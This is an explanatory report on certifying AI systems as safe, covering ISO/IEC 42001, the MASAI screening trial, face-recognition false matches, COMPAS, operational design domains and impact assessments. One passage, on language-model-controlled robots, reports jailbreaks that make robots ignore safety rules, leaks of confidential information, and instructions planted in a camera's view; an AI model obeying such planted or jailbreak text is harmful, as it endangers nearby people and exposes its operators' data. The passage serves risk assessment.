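# Certifying AI systems as safe: criteria for each application, and reassessment when a system is put to a new use

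## What a safety certificate for an AI system claims

A safety certificate for an AI system is a formal statement by a responsible body that a specified object meets specified criteria under specified conditions. The object might be a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images, or a terminal that opens a door when it recognises a face. Certification is routine in aerospace, nuclear power, food and medical devices, where regulators set requirements and companies use certificates to demonstrate that they comply. It came later to AI. Early in 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation talked to experts from older fields, and its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, since a certifier needs an agreed standard to check something against.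 Many AI standards were still drafts at the time. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI, came out in December 2023, and by the summer of 2026 the companies holding certificates against it included a maker of fingerprint readers and a cryptocurrency exchange.

Anyone who issues a certificate for an AI system, or decides whether to rely on one, needs to know how to set the criteria for a particular application and what happens to the certificate when the application changes. For example, a hospital might take software meant for routine screening of healthy women and use it on patients who have already found a lump.

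### The five elements of a certificate

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards together. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as third-party attestation. An attestation is a statement, made after a review and a decision, that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. A third party is independent of the provider of the thing being certified and has no interest in using it. A maker's attestation about its own product is called a declaration.

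A usable certificate has five elements: an object, criteria, conditions of use, evidence, and a body that answers for the result. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is a good example, although it led to publications rather than a certificate. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

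The certified program was Transpara, version 1.7.0. A certificate needs the version number as well as the product name because performance figures can differ between versions. In the retrospective cohort study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 of a mammography model with clearance in the United States and a European CE mark gave its highest suspicion score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. Version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, the two versions hardly differed (45.0 and 44.5 per cent).

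MASAI's main criterion was that the rate of interval cancers with AI support could be no more than 20 per cent above the rate under ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so even the upper end of the interval is within the limit. The conditions were those of the Swedish national programme at four sites in the south-west of the country. The software sorted examinations for reading by one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious findings. The evidence was a randomised trial. For other objects it may be a laboratory test, an inspection that rests partly on professional judgement, or an audit, in which assessors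 gather information and judge it against requirements set in advance.

Nobody answers for the trial's result once the researchers have published it, whereas a certifier remains responsible for its decision. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the certifier keeps a certificate valid through surveillance, meaning repeated assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it when the certified object no longer meets the requirements. The certifier also needs accreditation, in which another body vouches for its competence. For example, the certification company Bureau Veritas reports in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that the accreditation body Accredia has accredited it to certify AI management. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) still gives the standard definition, but the forum ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and refers readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation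 for current information.

Even a complete certificate claims less than a buyer may assume. ISO and IEC say that the assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. They also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A claim that a system will be safe to use next year can therefore only be confirmed as plausible, however good the evidence.

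### Why "safe AI" needs a named application

Hazard, harm and risk have fixed meanings in safety work. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk as one that people accept "in a given context".

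A claim that an AI system is safe cannot be tested unless it specifies an application. For example, the same face-recognition software, with the same error rates, could control the door of an office canteen or of a hospital's drug store. A false match at the canteen lets in a stranger. At the drug store it may let in a thief, and a false refusal may keep a nurse from a medicine that a patient needs within minutes. The two uses differ in exposure, severity and the error rate that anyone would tolerate. If no application is specified, a tester has no severity to estimate and no limit to compare the error rate with, so no result could count as a failure.

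Some tests need no application. A laboratory can measure how often a model confuses two people in a fixed set of photographs, or whether a printed mask fools it. Such results are useful, but a certificate based on the mask test should say "resistant to printed masks" rather than "safe". Whether the resistance is high enough still depends on the particular door. For ordinary goods, ISO/IEC similarly recommend "slip resistant floor-covering" over "safe floor-covering", because the public tends to take "safe" as protection from all hazards.

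### Four objects that certifiers examine

A certificate with "AI" in its title may cover an organisation's management, a model, a complete system, or a system in one particular use. Buyers easily confuse these, mostly because companies advertise the management certificate alongside their products.

The standard behind this certificate is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023). It contains requirements for an "AI management system", meaning policies, responsibilities and processes, not software. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, whatever its size. The organisation decides and documents which of its activities are in scope. Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI against them, and examines how each system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect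 individuals and societies. It chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in an annex. It may leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission in a "statement of applicability". Designated managers accept whatever risk remains. The organisation then carries out internal audits and management reviews. Because each organisation sets its own level of acceptable risk, two companies can hold the same certificate while tolerating very different risks.

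Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door terminals, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in July 2026. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that an independent accredited body had examined the company's policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices. The certificate covers AI for fingerprint and face authentication in the BioStation and BioEntry terminal ranges and in the BioStar platform that processes their data. Suprema's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification FAQ* (2026) states that ISO/IEC 42001 "is not a performance certification for individual devices", and that the certificate does not guarantee compliance with any particular law or cover AI outside its scope. The FAQ does not name the certifier, so a buyer should ask for the certificate itself.

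Hanchul Kim, Suprema's chief executive, said customers need to know that the AI is "not only accurate, it is also governed responsibly and verified independently". The audit concerns governance, so a hospital that wants to know how often a BioStation terminal would admit a stranger to its drug store has to get that figure from a test of the terminal, preferably with its own staff and in its own corridor. Under Bureau Veritas's rule for clients with older management certificates, such as ISO 9001 for quality, the mark covers "your management system, not your products". The breadth of the standard also suggests that certification doesn't measure how well a particular product works. KuCoin (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange, announced in August 2026 that it too had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A management certificate still has some value to a buyer as evidence that an outsider has checked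 whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks and documents how it deals with them.

In this field, Suprema is called the provider because it puts the terminals on the market under its own name, and the hospital is called the deployer because it uses one in its own work. ISO and IEC group the roles differently. They class AI deployers, developers and testers as "AI producers", and Suprema holds its certificate as an "AI Producer".

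Certificates differ in what they cover and in the criteria they apply. *IEEE CertifAIEd*, a programme from the IEEE Standards Association, is open to individuals as well as organisations, and its criteria concern transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The words "certified AI" in a brochure could therefore refer to a person's training in ethics.

A model is the trained part of the software that turns an image into a score. Testers can run it on stored cases as often as they like, as in the comparison of versions 1.7 and 2.1. A complete system also includes the scanner or camera, the screens, the arrangements for unusable inputs, and the thresholds that turn a score into an action. In MASAI, one radiologist read each examination with a score from 1 to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10. If a hospital moved that threshold, the radiologists' workload would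 change, and perhaps the number of cancers they found, even though the model stayed the same.

An AI system in a particular use includes the people who work with it and the people it affects. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and argues that a model's benchmark score is no substitute for evaluating the clinician and the system together. In one randomised trial in the review, doctors with access to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. A certificate for the model would have recorded 92 per cent, but a hospital that bought the model to help its doctors would have got something like 76 per cent. The distinction between the two measurements still applies to current systems, though the size of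 the gap may not, because this was a single trial on written cases with a model that others have long since overtaken.

Risk depends on exposure and context, so a claim that an AI system is safe needs evidence about the system in a particular use. Few certificates are that specific. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme from the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria that ties each certificate to a defined application domain, with minimum performance requirements and a statistical test on independent samples. The paper notes that accredited schemes at the time dealt mostly with management practices or single aspects of performance. TÜV Austria's scheme was not accredited and was not one of the assessment routes under the EU's AI Act.

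### Counting a system's errors

Much of the evidence about a system in use consists of counts of right and wrong answers, which are informative only if the cases are new to the system. Developers fit a model to training data, and they should keep a separate set, the test data, unused until the end, because a model can do well on training cases by memorising them. This separation fails easily. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues have found images from a single video sequence in both the training data and the test data, so the test contained near-copies of images the model had been trained on. Even properly separate test data predict performance on future cases only if those cases come from the same kind of source.

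MASAI provides counts from real use. Hernstrom and colleagues report that among 53,043 women who had AI-supported screening, 1,110 were recalled for further examination and 338 had cancers detected, which leaves 772 false alarms. The interval-cancer rate in Gommers and colleagues corresponds to about 82 women whose cancer the screening did not detect. Subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
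|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 | 772 | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 | 51,851 | 51,933 |
| All women | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the screening recalled, here 338 out of 420 (80.5 per cent). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it did not recall, here 51,851 out of 52,623 (98.5 per cent). Prevalence is the share of women screened who had cancer, here 420 out of 53,043 (about 0.8 per cent). The sensitivity and specificity are for radiologists and software working together, not Transpara alone.

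Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, would be a poor criterion here. It was 98.4 per cent in this group, but a program that never recalled anybody would have reached 99.2 per cent while finding no cancers.

The share of recalled women who have cancer also depends on prevalence. Of the 1,110 women recalled, 338 had cancer, or about 30 per cent. If a clinic used the same arrangement on 10,000 women, 10 per cent of whom had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would recall about 805 women with cancer and 135 without, so 86 per cent of recalls would be right. In a population of 10,000 with ten cancers, it would find eight and raise about 150 false alarms, so 5 per cent of recalls would be right. Sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because a tumour that a woman has already felt is likely to look different on an X-ray from one that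 only screening can find.

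## Describe the application and whom it affects

Before setting criteria for an AI system, somebody has to write down what the system will do, under what conditions, and whom it will affect. Even software that has passed many tests needs this description, because the same error by the same program can delay one person by a few seconds and keep another in jail for several months.

### One face matcher in two uses

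Face-recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports that the photographs show the same person. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Apple gives a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones, and warns that the rate is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13.

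A phone makes one comparison at each attempt, so a stranger who picks it up has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting in. Now suppose a police force uses a matcher with the same false match rate to search ten million police photographs for a face from a shop camera. If the person on camera is not in the collection, the expected number of false candidates is the number of photographs (N) times the false match rate (FMR):

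N × FMR = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is more than 99.99 per cent. If the collection contains the culprit's photograph and the software finds it, that photograph is one of about eleven candidates.

| | Unlocking a phone | Searching ten million police photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in each use | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected false matches | 0.000001 when a stranger tries | About 10 |
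| Who bears a false match | The owner, who chose the feature | Someone who does not know about the search |
| What that person can do | Switch the feature off and use a passcode | Find an alibi or a lawyer, usually after the police have acted |

The police could raise the threshold, but to get one false candidate in every hundred searches, they would need a false match rate of one in a billion, and the software would then miss more of the people it should find. This calculation is only a first estimate, because with some algorithms the number of false candidates stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Many investigators use no threshold, and their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces even when the right person is absent. Current algorithms are very good at finding someone who is in the collection, but this doesn't help an innocent person who happens to have the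 most similar face. In 2026 the algorithms could pick out Grother's portrait from 2004 among 12 million others, using photographs taken in shadow or in full profile.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the US constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had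 no corroborating evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. It doesn't give the number of searches, so the error rate is unknown, and the count probably misses people who never learned that a match led to their arrest.

False matches also affect some groups more than others. Grother reports that one algorithm from 2023, at a single fixed threshold, falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The number of false matches in a search also depends on whose photographs are in the collection. In one of Grother's illustrations, a collection holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of one in ten million. The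 police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the collection, and matches across groups never occur. The expected number of false matches is 200 in the first group and 8 in the second, although the second group has four times as many photographs. A tester could not have predicted this difference from the algorithm's overall error rate alone.

Human review reduces the risk, but less than one might hope. People are worse than current software at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired, rushed or untrained. The software also shows the reviewer the most similar faces from a very large collection, which are the hardest to tell apart.

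The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, defines the two uses separately (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). "Biometric verification" is a one-to-one check against data the person provided earlier, while "biometric identification" compares a person with a database. When police use a system to identify people from recorded images, the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. In general, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers may waive this requirement for the police if they consider it disproportionate.

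### COMPAS and the health-cost score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe built it to help corrections departments manage their cases. Judges later began to see its scores at sentencing.

*Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), describes the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's high COMPAS score, the judge rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS, testified at a later hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given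 that without the score. This is a single case, but the judge's statement is unusually direct evidence that the score lengthened a sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the scores, as long as a score did not decide the sentence. It also required reports containing scores to include warnings that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores are based on group data, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that the program was meant for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Eric Loomis, the defendant, could check the answers that went into his score but not how the program weighed them.

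The consequences of a wrongly high score depend on who uses it. A caseworker may assign someone to more supervision or to a treatment programme that they do not need, but can often reverse this a few months later. A judge may add months of imprisonment. The choice of error rate also matters more in sentencing. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Both findings can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Northpointe's finding is useful to a department dividing up its supervision budget, but a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

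In the other case, US hospitals and insurers used a program to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing time and appointments. The program did its technical task well, which was to rank patients by how much their care would probably cost. Its users took this ranking as a measure of how much care each patient needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

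Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the extra care automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8 on average). The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. This lower spending led to lower scores. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had qualified equally, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They and the developer then tried a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

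Unlike COMPAS, this program was used for the purpose its maker sold it for. Its accurate cost forecasts would have suited an insurer's budget, but they were a poor measure of need. A test of the program against its own specification would have found nothing wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that safety engineers have to look for harm that arises when a system meets its specification, as well as harm from failures. A description of an application should therefore state both the quantity the system predicts and the quantity the decision requires.

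### The portability trap, and hazards that travel

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, coined the term "portability trap" for the failure to see that an algorithm built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They think the trap is easy to fall into because computer scientists value code that works anywhere. Machine-learning researchers group problems by the form of the input and output, so sorting defendants and job applicants both look like "classification". That description omits who acts on the output, what they may do with it, and what people in that setting consider fair. Selbst and colleagues argue from concepts and examples and do not measure how often reuse goes wrong, so their work supports checking a new setting but does not show that failure there is likely.

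One could object that many hazards do not depend on the setting. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) review research on robots controlled by language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text). Four-legged robots and driving assistants inherited the models' weakness to "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. Commercial robots have also disclosed confidential information in response to simple prompts. Similarly, the unequal error rates in face matching come with the algorithm wherever someone installs it. If certifiers had to discover every weakness afresh for each application, they would waste a great deal of effort and probably miss some weaknesses.

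Different applications may share a weakness, but the risk it poses depends on the application. A jailbroken chatbot may print dangerous text, whereas a jailbroken robot can walk into someone. The hazard may also change with the equipment. Perlo and colleagues point out that an attacker could place an instruction where a robot's camera will see it, and that defences designed for text alone or images alone may not account for this. A certifier can therefore start from a list of weaknesses found elsewhere, add those that the new equipment introduces, and reassess the consequences for the people in the new setting. Such a list is most needed for general-purpose models, because so many products are built on them.

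### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The description should start with the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider states it in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A certifier should read the brochure as well as the manual, because a sales claim that a screening program "also helps with symptomatic patients" can widen the intended purpose beyond what the engineers tested.

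A useful statement of purpose specifies the system's inputs and outputs, who receives the outputs, and which decision they use them to make. It also lists related decisions that the system is not meant for. For COMPAS, it might have read: "This system estimates the risk of reoffending for corrections staff who decide on treatment and supervision after sentencing. It is not meant for deciding the length of a sentence." People could then at least have recognised its later use in sentencing as a new use.

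The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks of such misuse along with those of the intended use. The duty covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

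Osorio's case shows why a prohibition in a manual may be a weak safeguard. The complaint alleges that the Florence police department's own policy allows face recognition to be used only as a source of leads, not to establish identity, and that the detective did not adequately verify the suspect's identity. After more than a dozen wrongful arrests, a provider should be able to foresee this behaviour. Under the Act's sensible order of measures, the provider first removes or reduces a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for what remains, and also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Here, the software could be designed to show no single "match" and to require a record of independent evidence before an officer can export a name.

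The deployer in turn depends on the provider's instructions. The Act requires these instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that users can expect, and the known circumstances that may reduce that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable misuse that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They have to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so a hospital or police force may have to ask for it.

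### The operational design domain

A system's purpose does not specify the physical conditions in which it has to work. Engineers of self-driving cars record these conditions in an operational design domain, which sets limits on factors such as road type, weather and time of day. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the same idea to any AI-based system in aviation (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*).

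An operational design domain has two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude or a car's speed. The ontology describes how the parameters constrain each other. A car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed, and a safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. A taxonomy alone can therefore include combinations that nobody has considered. If a delivery robot may travel at up to 10 km/h, on slopes of up to 8 per cent and on wet ground, then it may also descend a wet 8 per cent slope at full speed.

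Face recognition has similar limits, which Grother calls a "capture envelope", on the angle of the head, lighting, expression, sharpness, resolution and anything that covers the face. In one of Grother's examples, the head may tilt up to 8 degrees to the side and turn or nod up to 5 degrees. The software can fail to recognise somebody in an image outside the envelope. It may also match a tiny face from a distant camera to the wrong person, because some algorithms give high similarity scores to two different people at very low resolution. Describing the input only as "photographs of faces" would allow such an image.

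Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each application. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Besides physical conditions, her domains cover the field of application, the people involved, the components and interfaces through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and equipment. Assessors check combinations of these elements for hazards. One of her examples combines health care, training data and race. If a skin-cancer program was trained on too few images of darker skin, it may classify a cancer on such skin as harmless. The method helps assessors find hazards but not estimate how likely each one is, which Khlaaf leaves to further research.

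Experts usually write the operational design domain early in development, and Christensen and colleagues argue that for complex systems it often ends up incomplete, because nobody can specify all the relationships in advance. They propose to derive it from recorded data instead. Each recorded operating condition becomes an anchor point. A function αᵢ(x) gives a value near 1 for conditions x that closely resemble anchor i, and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The method combines all the anchors into a single value:

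α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new condition belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using held-out data. If they also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the method shrinks the regions around nearby anchors until it excludes every such example. Tests of the method used artificial data and one aviation case.

Such a method could catch combinations that an expert would overlook, and a monitor can check against the resulting domain during operation. But the data cover only the conditions in which a system has operated or somebody chose to collect examples, and these may differ from the conditions in which it is safe. A rare but dangerous condition may be missing from the data. An expert's list and a domain derived from data are likely to have different gaps, so it makes sense to prepare both and investigate where they differ.

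### The sampling rule

An operational design domain says which cases are allowed, but it need not say how often each kind of case occurs. Christensen and colleagues deliberately ignore how many times a condition appears in the data when they draw the boundary. A performance figure cannot do without that information, because a system can be excellent on common cases and useless on rare ones. TÜV Austria therefore asks for a statistical definition of the application domain, which Schweighofer and colleagues divide into three parts:

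1. How cases arise: the process that produces the inputs, and the setting in which the system operates.
2. Technical conditions: the equipment, settings and other controllable requirements for the inputs, such as the resolution of a camera.
3. Sampling rule: how to draw independent test cases from the whole domain, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

An informed person can use the first two parts to decide whether the system applies to a given case, and the third to interpret the reported performance. In the paper's example, a program looks for scratches on painted metal parts that a certain machine produces at several sites in Austria. A company that has the same type of machine and wants to use the program first checks that its parts have the right sizes and colours and that its photographs meet the technical requirements. Then it looks at the accuracy, which is 80 per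 cent.

Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. If the testers drew parts at random from production, overall accuracy is the average for the two colours, weighted by their shares:

0.8 × (accuracy on blue) + 0.2 × (accuracy on red) = 0.8

A program that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red part satisfies this equation. If the testers instead drew equal numbers of each colour, both weights would be 0.5, and this program would score only 50 per cent. To score 80 per cent, a program would have to be right about at least 60 per cent of the red parts, even if it made no mistakes on blue ones.

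If red parts are very rare, sampling each colour equally gives them far more weight than they have in production, and the overall accuracy no longer predicts how many mistakes the factory will see. A simple solution is to sample enough of each colour, report the accuracy for each, and then calculate an overall figure for the buyer's own mix. A company that makes only red parts would then see that the program was useless to it. The same applies to groups of people, though people can't be changed to suit the software as a part can be repainted. The pass-or-fail criteria set how accurate the system must be for each group.

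In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues often found domain definitions that left out something important. Some developers had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they meant to sell it throughout Europe. Others had not specified how the recording equipment was set up. Developers also imitated difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither the training nor the test included the real conditions.

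The table below shows a possible short description of an invented application, a face-recognition terminal on the door of a hospital's drug storeroom.

| Part of the description | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Unlocks the door for authorised staff who present a badge and look at the terminal |
| Uses ruled out | Identifying people from stored images; recording working hours |
| Foreseeable misuse | A nurse holds the door for a colleague; security staff search stored images after a theft |
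| How cases arise | 400 staff on day and night shifts, many wearing masks, and an occasional visitor who tries the door |
| Technical conditions | Named terminal and software version, mounting height, corridor lighting, one face in view |
| Sampling rule | Random attempts from four weeks of all shifts, with extra attempts by staff in masks, reported separately |
| People affected | Staff, patients waiting for medicine, and visitors whom the camera records |

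Small details in such a table can change the risk considerably. With a badge, the terminal makes one comparison. If the hospital drops the badge to save time, the terminal must compare each face with those of all 400 staff. At one false match per million comparisons, a stranger's chance of getting in on each attempt rises from one in a million to one in 2,500.

### Recording the effects on people

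The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong, because the people affected by a system are often not its users. Khlaaf gives assessors a list they can work through, which distinguishes the people who operate a model, the people it produces results about, and the people whose data went into it. The list also includes the workers who label training data, some of whom have to read disturbing material. For the police search, it would include everyone in the photograph collection, most of whom have nothing to do with the crime under investigation.

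Governments have turned this kind of record into formal procedures. The AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It asks for:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
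- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on the market, and updates the assessment if any of these elements changes.

The questions would be useful for a police force that wanted to search stored photographs. It would have to describe the people in the collection, the consequences of a false match and how people could complain. But the duty applies only to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act except critical infrastructure, and to other private companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants would therefore be exempt. A hospital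 would also be exempt if its breast-screening software counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, since the duty does not cover systems classified as high-risk on that basis.

The article also does not oblige the deployer to consult the people affected or to measure error rates for each group, and no authority has to approve the assessment before use begins. In "similar cases" a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work for a second hospital with the same patients and procedures. But the article does not define "similar", so a deployer could judge similarity by the software rather than by the people and fall into the portability trap.

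Canada's version is older and produces a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Departments answer questions about why they want automation, how the algorithm works, where the data come from and what kind of decision is involved. They also answer questions about how the decision affects people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, and about safeguards such as consultation, data quality checks and ways to challenge a decision. Departments must publish the results and revise the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.

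The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the possible score. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as more extensive outside review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. If the department's safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the impact score falls by 15 per cent. For example, a system with 55 per cent of the possible impact points would start at level III. Safeguards that met the 80 per cent threshold would lower its score to about 47 per cent, which would move it to level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision.

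A score makes it harder for a department to describe serious effects vaguely and then do nothing about them. But because the score is a sum of the answers, a grave and irreversible harm to a few people may not raise the level much if the other answers are mild. Departments also answer the questions themselves. They report whether they have a process for testing data for bias, but the questionnaire sets no maximum error rate. Since the directive applies only to federal departments, it would not have covered a provincial hospital that used a cost score to choose its patients, or a city police force that searched its own photographs.

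## Turn the application's hazards into pass-or-fail criteria

Once somebody has described the application, the certifier needs criteria that the system can fail. Schweighofer and colleagues take the first thresholds from the business case and the law, then adjust them after a risk analysis. They want this done before or soon after development starts. In their audits, some developers had relied on overall accuracy without checking which kinds of error were dangerous, and some had not properly considered the consequences of a wrong prediction.

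IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine, is a useful case for following these steps. The program examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary from April 2018, number DEN180001. Health-care providers may use the program only to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not previously with retinopathy, and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that the program is now called LumineticsCore.

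### List the hazards, including those of a system that works

The FDA's summary lists three risks. A false positive may lead to unnecessary procedures, a false negative may delay treatment, and an operator may fail to take good enough photographs. Each has countermeasures, such as clinical testing for the first two and training for the third.

A program can also create a hazard when it works as designed. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and that the program flagged only five of them. The program does not look for glaucoma, so its failure to flag the other six was not an error. But a patient who gets a clear result might skip the examination at which a doctor would have noticed the problem. The FDA dealt with this through the labelling,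 which warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should have a separate check.

Khlaaf thinks AI developers tend to overlook such hazards because they equate safety with getting a system to do what people want, which the field calls alignment. In engineering, a statement of what people want is a system requirement. Engineers derive safety requirements by asking whom the system could harm while meeting that requirement. In her example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this every time and still cause crashes, so the matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

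An alignment researcher could answer that people also want the car not to hit anyone, so a fully aligned car would be safe. The disagreement is then partly about terminology. Khlaaf's practical advice holds either way, because even a well-meant specification can omit hazards that nobody has thought of, so it needs a separate hazard analysis.

Her template for that analysis has one row per hazard. Assessors record where the hazard comes from, what triggers it, whom it could affect and how, and which measures would reduce it. In one row, a rounding problem leaves the speed limit undefined, and the car accelerates out of control. Assessors rate the risk before and after the countermeasures, and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

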